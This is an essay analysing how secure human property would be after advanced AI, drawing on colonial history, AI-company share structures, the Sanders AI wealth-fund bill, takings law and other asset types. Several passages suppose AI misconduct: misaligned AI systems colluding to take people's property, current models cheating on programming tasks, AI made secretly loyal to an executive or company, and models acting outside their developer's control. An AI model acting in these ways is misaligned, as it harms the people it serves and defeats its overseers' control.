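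Assadi argues from history that conquerors take everything less often than people suppose. British India is his most encouraging case. When British rule ended in 1947, more than 500 princely states still covered roughly two-fifths of the subcontinent.

Earlier, in the 1840s and 1850s, the East India Company had annexed several Indian states whose rulers died without a natural heir, and in 1856 it took the large state of Awadh. Much of northern India rebelled the next year. Several princes helped the British put the rebellion down, and the British then promised to leave the remaining princes in place. The princes kept their states because they were useful allies and because annexation had proved dangerous. Human owners whose work AI systems didn't need, and who had no means of resisting them, would have neither protection. The arrangement with the princes also ended soon after British rule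 did. Independent India absorbed the states and promised the princes yearly payments, which it abolished in 1971.

The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi, because they had done much of what he recommends. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution, courts, a newspaper and commercial farms. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land to white citizens by lottery. In 1838 soldiers forced out most of the Cherokee who remained, and thousands died.

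Assadi blames the Cherokee removal on racist ideology and the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that removal was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars against them became more costly. He may be right about the costs, but they did not prevent the removal, and they fell largely on people other than the Georgians who got the land. White landowners in Georgia also had no reason to think their own land would be taken next.

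Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which colonizers benefited from taking everything. British colonists arrived in 1803 and nearly wiped out the Aboriginal population within a few decades, though Aboriginal Tasmanian communities still exist. He says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. But in the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, an agent of the colonial government, traveled among the surviving groups and persuaded them to leave by making promises that the government did not keep. Most of the people the government sent to Flinders Island died there, largely from disease.

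The colonists could therefore talk to the Tasmanians, but they took everything anyway. This weakens the hope that people would be safe because AI can communicate with them. Assadi's broader conclusion is better supported: a group is in most danger when a much stronger society meets it suddenly and the two share no legal system. The Cherokee case shows that sharing some law does not protect the weaker side if the stronger side controls enforcement.

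### AI that follows its developers' rules

All these arguments assume AI that would take human property if it benefited from doing so. The blogger Scott Alexander, replying to *On owning galaxies*, considered AI that would not. He agreed that nobody would keep anything if AI were misaligned. AI aligned with what is morally best might redistribute all wealth, but he pointed out that mainstream research isn't trying to build AI of that kind.

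He thought there was a strong possibility of a more ordinary outcome, in which the existing government and economy carry on into the new era and money could keep its value. Developers already write specifications, documents that describe how their models should behave, and train models to follow them. A specification might tell an AI to serve its users well, obey national law and defer to a corporate board on certain questions. The existing system could survive if that training still worked on far more capable AI. The people in charge would be rich and would want to preserve the system, and nobody would have time to design another.

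Other commenters doubted the training would hold up. One noted that current models cheat on programming tasks, which suggests they have not fully absorbed their rules. Alexander answered that no existing method is good enough, but that if people survive, this may be the method someone makes work.

Another objection was that a chief executive might secretly make the AI loyal to himself. Alexander thought this would be hard, because the executive would need a skilled alignment team to cooperate and would have to hide the plan from the rest of the company and the government. A commenter replied that a whole company might more easily turn its AI against everyone else. Alexander's argument is weaker here, because it relies on insiders objecting, and they might object less if they all stood to gain.

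Wealth could also survive without bringing much influence. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander helped write, there are trillionaires who rank below the small circle of people controlling the AI. They could still live off their wealth, but would have little say in large decisions.

### Speed, coordination and alignment

The disagreements fall into three groups, and evidence about one says little about the others.

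| Subject | What people disagree about | Human property is safer if |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Whether one AI will pull far ahead of the rest | Several AI systems stay close in ability |
| Speed | Whether AI systems will depend on human law before they could overthrow it | They spend years owning and trading under it |
| Coordination | Whether AI systems could agree to rob people and spare each other | They can't trust one another to keep the deal |
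| Coordination | Whether robbing people would frighten other AI systems | Many of them expect to become obsolete |
| Alignment | Whether trained AI would obey the law when breaking it paid | Training still works on AI smarter than its trainers |
| Alignment | Whose wishes obedient AI would serve | Its rules protect all owners, and insiders can't secretly change them |

Whether AI systems would respect human property depends most on alignment. If they reliably obeyed a law that protected everyone's property, owners would not need them to be evenly matched or to deter one another. If alignment failed, owners would depend on both a slow transition and poor coordination among the AI systems, because a slow transition would not help much if the systems eventually formed a reliable alliance, and poor coordination would not help if one AI could win without allies.

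Hanson, Salib and Goldstein, and Assadi are therefore best read as describing a second line of defense. They argue that even misaligned AI would have some reason to leave people alone, which is most convincing while people still have something to offer or could do serious damage. The argument is weakest for an owner living on dividends decades later, as forecasts of lasting family fortunes assume.

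### Losing property to a lawful tax

People could also lose their property to AI systems that never broke a law. AI systems that could vote or advise governments on taxes might favor high taxes on land and energy. These taxes would apply equally to everyone, but only the most productive users could afford them.

A tax can take most of the value of people's land even if nobody steals it and the land registry is accurate. Suppose an acre could earn $500,000 a year as a site for solar panels and computers, and the government takes 90 percent of what each acre could earn. An AI company using the acre this way would pay $450,000 and keep $50,000. A family living on the acre with an income of $100,000 could not pay the tax and would have to sell. At a 5 percent return, a buyer would pay about $1 million for the $50,000 a year left after tax, compared with $10 million for the same land untaxed.

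Something similar happened in Bengal, where many old families lost their estates within about twenty years of a law meant to make landownership secure. In 1793 the East India Company recognized the zamindars, who had collected land revenue, as owners of their estates and fixed their taxes permanently at a high level. It then auctioned the land of those who paid late.

AI systems' fear that their own property would be taken next also gives humans some protection against heavy taxes, because less productive AI systems would struggle to pay them too. But a tax can be targeted at humans more easily than theft can. Legislators could exempt computing equipment, or set the rate just above what people can afford and below what the least productive AI systems can.

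Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should have political rights. They observe that foreign companies and immigrants who can't vote still own property in the US, and that governments rarely impose ruinous taxes on them because they value their business. This is more reassuring for AI systems in a country governed by people than it would be for people in a country governed by AI, unless the AI still valued people's business. Communities such as the Amish survive among richer and more technologically advanced neighbors, and US law exempts many Amish from Social Security taxes, but the Amish can vote and they support themselves.

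Keeping humans in control of taxation would address this danger more directly than strengthening legal guarantees of ownership. It would work only as long as AI systems accepted the results of human votes and voters could still understand what a proposed tax would do.

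## How secure shares in AI companies are

If AI comes to do most paid work, much of the world's income could go to the companies that build it, so their shares seem well worth owning. Most shares combine a claim on a company's profits with a vote on who runs it. An owner can lose one and keep the other. For example, a court transferred the votes of Nexperia's owner to an administrator, but the owner kept its claim on profits. Outside investors in the leading AI companies have never had much control over them.

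### What OpenAI told its early investors

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and set up a company in 2019 to raise money. The company's operating agreement warned investors that they could lose everything and that it might never make a profit. It advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Investors might keep their claim and be paid in full, but find that the money no longer mattered much. Such a warning also protects a company against lawsuits, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI expected.

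The agreement also capped profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps went to the nonprofit. A $10 million investment could therefore return at most $1 billion, even if the stake would have been worth $20 billion without the cap. The cap would cost investors the most if AI succeeded on a huge scale, which is when people hope AI shares will protect them.

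In October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps and received about a quarter of the company, plus the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The nonprofit can still appoint the entire board (Porcaro, *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, 2026), so investors gained a larger claim on income but no more power to choose directors.

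The profit cap was mainly meant to govern what happened after AGI, but it lasted only about six years. Ending it favored investors, but shareholders who don't choose the board would have limited means of preventing a later revision that went against their interests.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026. In November it priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

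Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure that US companies file before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock. These classes almost completely separate the right to income from control over the company.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
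| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F | One share, held by a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | None |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain matters | None |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and are meant to keep it to its public purpose. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against that purpose and the interests of the people the company affects.

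Each Anthropic co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own about 9 percent of the company, judging by the offering price and valuation. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them together with less than 2 percent of the company and 50.1 percent of the vote. Issuing new shares reduces every shareholder's claim on profits but can't reduce the co-founders' share of the vote.

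If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split the way the public's votes do. The share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then decide more matters, but the trustees would still choose most directors because the Trust's share has no end date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. He adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

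Shares with weak voting rights can still earn good returns. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on US technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The figures don't show that founder control caused the better returns, because founders of the most promising companies can probably insist on keeping control.

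Shareholders' claim on profits also has weaknesses. Mowshowitz tells them to expect no dividends, so for now they can get money from their shares only by selling them. He also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. The company may pay for much of this from revenue, but it may also issue more shares. That would reduce existing holders' percentage of the company, but they wouldn't lose value if the new shares sold at a fair price, because the company would receive money in exchange.

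Shareholders could also lose everything without any government action. Anthropic warns in the filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The company also warns that its models might act outside its control. Class A holders bear these risks but have almost no say in how the company manages them.

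### What the government owes for property it takes

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Courts interpret "public use" broadly and usually set compensation at the property's market value, measuring what the owner lost rather than what the government gained. The clause therefore protects an owner's wealth much better than it protects the asset itself, because an owner who wants to keep the asset can still have to accept money for it.

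A president also needs legal authority to seize a company. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not do this without authorization from Congress.

Keith Porcaro, who writes on technology law, argues that the government might be able to take control of Anthropic for much less than its market value. In his example, a simple company has 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all of them would cost the government $200 million, but 51 percent would cost $102 million and give it the same power to replace the board. At Anthropic, the government could instead take only the Class F and Class T shares, which control the company and have no claim on its profits.

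Porcaro thinks the compensation for those two shares would be more than zero, since control of Anthropic has some value. But it might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking in its public offering when he wrote. Class A holders would keep their shares, and they might struggle to show that the government had taken anything from them. They had bought into a company whose directors may put its public purpose ahead of profit, and Anthropic had warned them in the filing that the Trust might act against their financial interests.

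Porcaro suggests that the filing may omit the risk of nationalization, but Nolan lists it among the risks the filing covers. Porcaro's main contribution is therefore the idea of a discount. He accepts that shareholders would sue, engineers might leave, and a court might be skeptical of such a novel approach. He also thinks an attempt to nationalize may be unlikely soon.

The discount could be smaller than he suggests. A judge might treat the seizure as one transaction and count the fall in the Class A price as part of what the government took. The founders might also be able to eliminate the Class F share by leaving their holding company, depending on how the charter applies after a seizure. The government would then have to rely on the Class T share, which is enough to elect most of the board.

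A government that took control of Anthropic's board would gain little if the company stopped working. Its engineers could resign, and it depends on other companies for computing power. But according to the filing, Anthropic's AI models write a "large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research. The more of this work they do, the less a government would lose if the engineers left. In the earlier model of a ruler's choice, this raises the fraction of output that continues after a seizure, while Anthropic's share structure might make a seizure easier.

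### The Sanders bill

In June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill that would give the public half of the largest AI companies without taking anyone's existing shares. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a tax that companies must pay in newly issued stock. Each company would issue the Treasury as many new shares as already existed, diluting every current owner's percentage by half.

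The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and the tax would then apply only to the AI business. Whenever a company later issued shares, including to pay employees, it would owe the Treasury an equal number. A company that paid too little would face a rate of 60 percent. The bill also tries to stop companies from moving abroad to avoid the tax.

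A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from lists supplied by congressional leaders and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund. It would vote the shares and put as many representatives on each company's board as the shares allowed. Those representatives would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this conflicted with other shareholders' financial interests, and nobody could sue them for doing so. Investors could therefore lose more than half the value of their stake, because the half they kept would be in a company with less reason to maximize profit.

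The bill would give the Treasury half of every class of stock. At Anthropic, that means half of the Class F votes and half of the Class A votes, or exactly 50 percent of the total. The Treasury couldn't outvote everyone else combined, but it would win whenever any other voter sided with it. It would also receive a second Class T share, and the bill provides no way to settle a disagreement between the commission and the Trust over who should sit on the board.

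Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, about $350 billion, or more than $1,000 for everyone in America by the office's estimate. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders said the money would come from dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have nothing to distribute unless it sold shares or borrowed.

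The bill went to committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) records no further step. Roll Call considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### Whether a tax paid in shares is a taking

The law professor Ilya Somin thinks the Sanders plan is unconstitutional. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), he argues that stock is private property and that taking half of it without payment is confiscation, just as seizing half of someone's house would be. He published this before the bill's text came out, so he was responding to a newspaper article by Sanders, not to the bill's mechanism of issuing new shares.

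Two other law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, developed the idea behind the bill. The government does not compensate people for ordinary taxes, and they argue that nothing requires a tax to be in cash. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds in the Chesapeake Bay. Bearer-Friend and Polcz contend that a tax could be collected in corporate stock in the same way.

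In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz justify the tax on stock partly as repayment. AI companies trained their models on the public's writing, images and conversations, often without permission, and they argue that the public should share in the result. They point to a 2025 settlement in which a judge gave a 23 percent stake in the facial recognition company Clearview AI to people whose data it had used. They also argue that the tax reaches companies that report no profit and so pay little income tax, and that owners can see what a company is planning before regulators can.

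They expect companies to sue, and they accept that the government would owe fair market value if a court ruled that the tax was a taking. At the fund's estimated size, the government would owe about $7 trillion, which would defeat the purpose of the tax. Companies could also argue that the tax violates the Constitution's rule that "direct" taxes must fall on the states in proportion to their population. Scholars disagree about which taxes that rule covers.

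*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) weakens the oyster precedent. A federal program had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent of it in one year, and the Supreme Court held that this was a taking. The government cited the oyster case in its defense, but the Court replied that the wild oysters had belonged to the state, whereas the raisins belonged to the growers. The Sanders bill describes AI as "a public resource", and its defenders could use this to argue that AI is more like the oysters, though shares in a company are very different from wild oysters in a public bay.

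But the raisin program was not a tax, and courts have rarely struck down a federal tax for taking too much. In 1916 the Supreme Court did leave room for treating a sufficiently arbitrary tax as confiscation, and a tax that falls on a few companies and gives the government board seats as well as revenue would be a good candidate. The bill seems more likely than an ordinary tax to be struck down, but it could survive, because no court has ruled on anything quite like it. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) takes no side and notes only that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill.

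Besides founders and venture capitalists, millions of people have money in AI companies through retirement accounts that hold the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight large technology companies with significant AI activities, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, make up more than 40 percent of the index's value. Account holders in the United States would receive payments from the fund, which for those with small savings could exceed what they lose to dilution, while foreign holders would bear the dilution but receive no payments.

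### Stakes that companies agree to

President Trump also wants the government to own part of the AI industry, but by agreement with the companies. In June 2026 he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public". OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and it was reportedly considering giving the government 5 percent of the company, according to Polcz and Bearer-Friend's *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026). Trump had already called for a national sovereign wealth fund in a February 2025 executive order, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. As of July 2026, the White House had published no details of any stakes in AI companies.

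The main precedent is the US government's purchase of 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell 2025) calls this a marked shift, because Washington had generally avoided owning parts of private companies for decades. The government paid about $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded to Intel. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the other shareholders kept almost all of their influence even though their percentage of the company fell. By Bearer-Friend and Polcz's count, the Trump administration has bought stakes in more than twenty companies.

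Even a small stake would give the government a reason to want AI companies to succeed. A 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Shareholders might accept some dilution if it meant the government would lose money by harming their company. Favored firms in Porfirio Díaz's Mexico bought security in much the same way, by giving powerful people a share of their profits.

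Bearer-Friend and Polcz regard such deals as corruption, in which companies pay the president to delay regulation. They also think the next administration could cancel the deals. Shareholders could therefore give up 5 percent in exchange for goodwill that ends when the president leaves office. A tax written into law would cost them ten times as much but would apply the same terms to every company.

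### Control without taking any shares

In 2026 the US government interfered with Anthropic's business twice without changing who owned its shares. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the resulting arrangement as a licensing system in practice, although the president's order on AI models disclaims any licensing requirement.

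The other dispute began earlier, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

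The Takings Clause offers little protection here, because companies can seldom win compensation for sales they lose when a regulation blocks them or the government chooses not to buy. Regulating a company is therefore a cheaper way to influence it than buying or seizing it. Anthropic warns in its filing that the Pentagon dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases, whoever wins in court.

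So far the visible damage to shareholders has been modest. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the three months after the models returned, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. Growth had slowed, but he attributes that mainly to stronger competition and problems with Anthropic's models. Investors still valued the company at $1.5 trillion in November, when the lawsuit was unresolved. A withdrawal that lasted a year would hurt shareholders more, because newer models would have overtaken the ones Anthropic could not sell.

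### What one holding could lose

Suppose someone owns 0.1 percent of a company worth $1.4 trillion, a holding worth $1.4 billion. If the company issued enough new shares to the government to give it half of the company, and the company's total value did not change, the holding would fall to 0.05 percent and be worth $700 million. A 10 percent chance of this lowers the holding's expected value by 5 percent, to $1.33 billion.

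The table compares this with other events. The 30 percent falls in the company's value are invented.

| Event | Value of the holding afterward | Fall in expected value if the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Government receives 5% in new shares | $1.33 billion | 0.5% |
| Government takes only the control shares, and the company loses 30% of its value | $980 million | 3% |
| Government receives 50% in new shares | $700 million | 5% |
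| Government receives 50% in new shares, and the company loses 30% of its value | $490 million | 6.5% |

Giving up a 5 percent stake for certain would cost the owner as much on average as a 10 percent chance of losing half. An owner who thought a law like Sanders's was more than 10 percent likely might therefore prefer the voluntary deal, if it really ended the threat.

The share price probably reflects some of this risk already. If other investors also see a 10 percent chance of a 50 percent transfer, the holding's $1.4 billion price includes a 5 percent discount, and it would be worth about $1.47 billion without the risk. Subtracting another 5 percent would count the same risk twice. A further adjustment makes sense only for an owner who thinks the market has misjudged the chance of a transfer.

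The simple calculation also assumes that a transfer is equally likely whether or not AI succeeds, but politicians have more reason to take half of the industry if it has become enormously rich and put many people out of work. Suppose the holding is equally likely to end up worth $200 million or $2.6 billion, which still averages $1.4 billion. If the chance of a transfer is zero at the lower value and 20 percent at the higher one, the overall chance is still 10 percent. But the expected loss rises from 5 percent to about 9 percent, because the transfer happens only when the holding is worth more. An owner who lost half at the higher value would still have $1.3 billion, nearly as much as they started with.

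## Land, data centers, money, cryptocurrency and public benefits compared

Few people hold most of their wealth in AI companies. A typical household has a home, some money in the bank and a right to a public pension, and a richer one may also have bonds, cryptocurrency or part of a data center. These holdings depend on different people and machines, so an upheaval that wipes out one could leave another almost untouched.

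### Land and the buildings on it

A landowner needs a register that records the title, police who will remove trespassers, and a tax bill lower than what the land earns. Owners cannot hide or move land, so William of Normandy and the Bolsheviks could seize it without having to hurry.

The usual argument for owning land is that nobody can make more of it. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander expects land on Earth, authentic old art and anything else in fixed supply to soar in value if humanity grows and spreads into space. Trammell and Patel think land could become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world. They also think the very rich might bid up the most beautiful beach, but not the million or so family homes around Kansas City.

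History gives limited support to the scarcity argument. Thomas Piketty estimates that Britain's farmland was worth about four years of national income in 1700 and less than a tenth of one year's income by 2010. The amount of land had hardly changed, but the rest of the economy had grown and Britain imported more of its food. City land did much better. The economists Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger attribute about 80 percent of the rise in house prices in 14 rich countries since the Second World War to land rather than construction costs. But people pay for city land largely to be near jobs, and labor-replacing AI would remove that reason.

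Land and buildings can change in value very differently. Suppose two properties each cost $400,000. One is a suburban house on a $100,000 plot, and the other is a farm with $360,000 of land and a $40,000 farmhouse. Over 20 years, the price of land triples, while the buildings lose 2 percent of their value a year. The suburban property ends up worth about $500,000 and the farm about $1.1 million. If total wealth grew 10 percent a year, both owners would still end up with a smaller share of it.

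Heavier taxes could cancel the owner's gain from land scarcity. Suppose a plot earns $10,000 a year in rent and buyers want a 5 percent return, so it sells for $200,000. If AI triples the rent, the price rises to $600,000. Now suppose the state adds a yearly tax of 10 percent of the land's price. Buyers then need rent equal to 15 percent of the price to cover the tax and their return, so the price falls back to $200,000. The state collects $20,000 of the $30,000 rent, and the owner keeps $10,000, the same as before the rent rose.

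Governments would have good reasons to tax land. It can't leave the country, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. Land rents would also rise just as automation was shrinking revenue from wage taxes. Estonia already taxes land but not the buildings on it, so the idea is practical.

Homeowners have often stopped such taxes by voting. In 1978 Californians passed Proposition 13, which capped the property tax at 1 percent of a property's assessed value and limited how fast that value could rise before a sale. A legislature that answered to homeowners would probably tax industrial land and spare family plots, but this protection would weaken if homeowners' votes lost influence.

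### Data centers and chips

A data center provides computing power, which would be the resource most in demand in an AI economy, but it needs a steady supply of electricity, cooling, network connections, spare parts and new chips. It is also a large building with heavy power lines running to it, so an enemy can easily find it.

On March 1, 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones directly hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Amazon said the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones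 damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). Banking and payment services suffered outages (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). A month later, an Iranian strike reportedly damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain again, one day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards had said they would target US companies (Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026).

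Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The March strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. The zones were designed to protect against fires and power cuts, and they did much less against an attacker who could choose several targets. Amazon could absorb the loss because it has sites on several continents, but an investor with all their money in one of those buildings would have been in serious trouble, especially since ordinary property insurance usually excludes war.

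A government can also seize a data center by occupying it, or control it more easily by threatening to cut off its electricity. The chips are small enough to carry away. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia chips and cash from a network smuggling the chips to China. Whoever seizes a data center will still need replacements, so an owner who controls the chip supply keeps some leverage.

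Estimates of how fast chips lose value differ. In 2025 Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of their servers over six years in their accounts, and Meta used five and a half. Amazon shortened the period for some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that the companies were overstating their profits because AI chips last only two or three years. The companies' defenders replied that customers still pay to use older chips for less demanding work.

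An owner's losses depend heavily on how long the computing equipment lasts. Suppose a data center cost $10 billion, with $6 billion spent on chips and other computing equipment and $4 billion on a building and power supply that last 25 years. If the equipment lasts six years, the owner loses about $1.2 billion of value in the first year. If it lasts three, the owner loses about $2.2 billion. Outside a war zone, aging is usually a larger threat than a military strike. A 2 percent yearly chance of a strike that destroyed everything would cost $200 million a year on average.

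Labor-replacing AI could slow the decline in chips' value for a while. If a chip could do the work of an accountant, owners would keep old chips running as long as the chips earned more than their electricity cost. But high profits would also draw more chips onto the market, and AI might design much better ones. An owner would have to keep reinvesting the income to keep the data center's value from falling. The building, the grid connection and the permission to use the site would probably hold their value longer than the machines inside.

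### Money, bonds and fast growth

A bank deposit is a claim on the bank, and a bond is a claim on its issuer. Both are promises of fixed sums, so their value depends on whether the bank or issuer is willing and able to pay, and on what the money will buy when it is paid.

At 10 percent inflation, a fixed sum of money loses 61 percent of its purchasing power in ten years. AI could raise or lower prices. Cheaper goods would help people who hold money, but a government that had lost its revenue from wage taxes might create money to pay its bills, as revolutionary France did with the assignat.

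A government can also default openly. In 2012 Greece made its private lenders exchange their bonds for new ones with less than half the face value. Stronger states have broken promises too. Many US bonds once had clauses guaranteeing payment in gold, but Congress canceled those clauses in 1933, and the next year the government raised the official price of gold from $20.67 an ounce to $35. The Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that Congress had no power to break the promise on the government's own bonds, but it gave the bondholder who sued no compensation.

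Good news about AI could hurt bondholders even if every issuer paid in full and consumer prices stayed stable. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish explain why in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2025). People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. Borrowers then have to offer higher interest to attract savings, which lowers the value of existing bonds that pay less. Interest rates also rise if people expect AI to kill them, because they have less reason to save. In data from many countries, Chow and his co-authors found that long-term interest rates after inflation tend to be higher where people expect faster growth.

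A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

Real interest rate = ρ + θg

Here g is expected growth, ρ is how impatient people are, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its appeal as people get richer. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, a promise to pay $1,000 of today's purchasing power would sell for these prices:

| Expected growth per year | Real interest rate | Price if due in 5 years | Price if due in 30 years |
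|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | $863 | $412 |
| 4% | 5% | $784 | $231 |
| 10% | 11% | $593 | $44 |

If investors suddenly expected 10 percent growth instead of 2 percent, the price of the 30-year promise would fall by 89 percent. An owner who waited 30 years would still get the promised $1,000 of purchasing power, but would have missed the chance to earn 11 percent elsewhere. Savers with short-term deposits would lose little and could soon lend at the new rate. Alexander therefore suggests stocks over bonds for anyone who expects explosive growth.

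Stocks are not perfectly safe either. Trammell and Patel expect automation to raise the dividends from an index fund, but they note, citing Chow and his co-authors, that stock prices may fall. Suppose θ in the formula is 2 and dividends grow as fast as the economy. At 2 percent growth, the interest rate is 5 percent and a share is worth about 33 times its yearly dividend. At 10 percent growth, the rate is 21 percent and the share is worth about 9 times its dividend. If growth jumped from 2 to 10 percent, anyone who had to sell immediately would lose almost three-quarters of the price. The price would recover in about 14 years, and shareholders would collect growing dividends in the meantime.

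The effect could be weaker than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that the people whose saving and investing set interest rates expect to share in the growth. Workers who fear losing their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down, and investors who don't believe in fast growth won't demand higher rates until they see it. Bond prices could therefore stay high for years and then fall quickly.

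### What Russia's frozen reserves are now

Central banks keep much of their savings in foreign currency, usually as bonds and deposits in other countries. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States and their allies blocked about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Most of it was at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium that does for much of Europe what DTC does in the United States. Many of the bonds have since matured, and Euroclear holds the proceeds as cash.

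Russia still holds title to these reserves but can't spend them, and others receive the income. Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026) put Euroclear's income from Russian assets at €3.6 billion for the year so far, 6 percent less than in the same period of 2025. Since 2024 the EU has sent most of the resulting profit to Ukraine.

The EU has so far not taken the reserves themselves. In December 2025 it made the freeze indefinite, but its leaders could not agree to use the money to back a loan to Ukraine and borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead. EU foreign ministers revived the idea of a seizure in an August 2026 letter, but acknowledged that it must not put undue financial risk on any one country (Blackburn (2026), in *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure*). In November, Euroclear's chief executive warned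 that handing over the assets could bankrupt the depository. The assets amount to about €185 billion, more than 80 percent of Euroclear's balance sheet, according to m24.ru's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026). Other governments with reserves in Europe might also start to doubt that their own money is safe there.

The Russian central bank is claiming about €200 billion from Euroclear, but Russia's courts can do little to help it recover the money. An EU regulation blocks the recovery, and the bank had to challenge that regulation in an EU court, which it did in September, as Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026) reported. The EU never had control over the gold that Russia stores at home.

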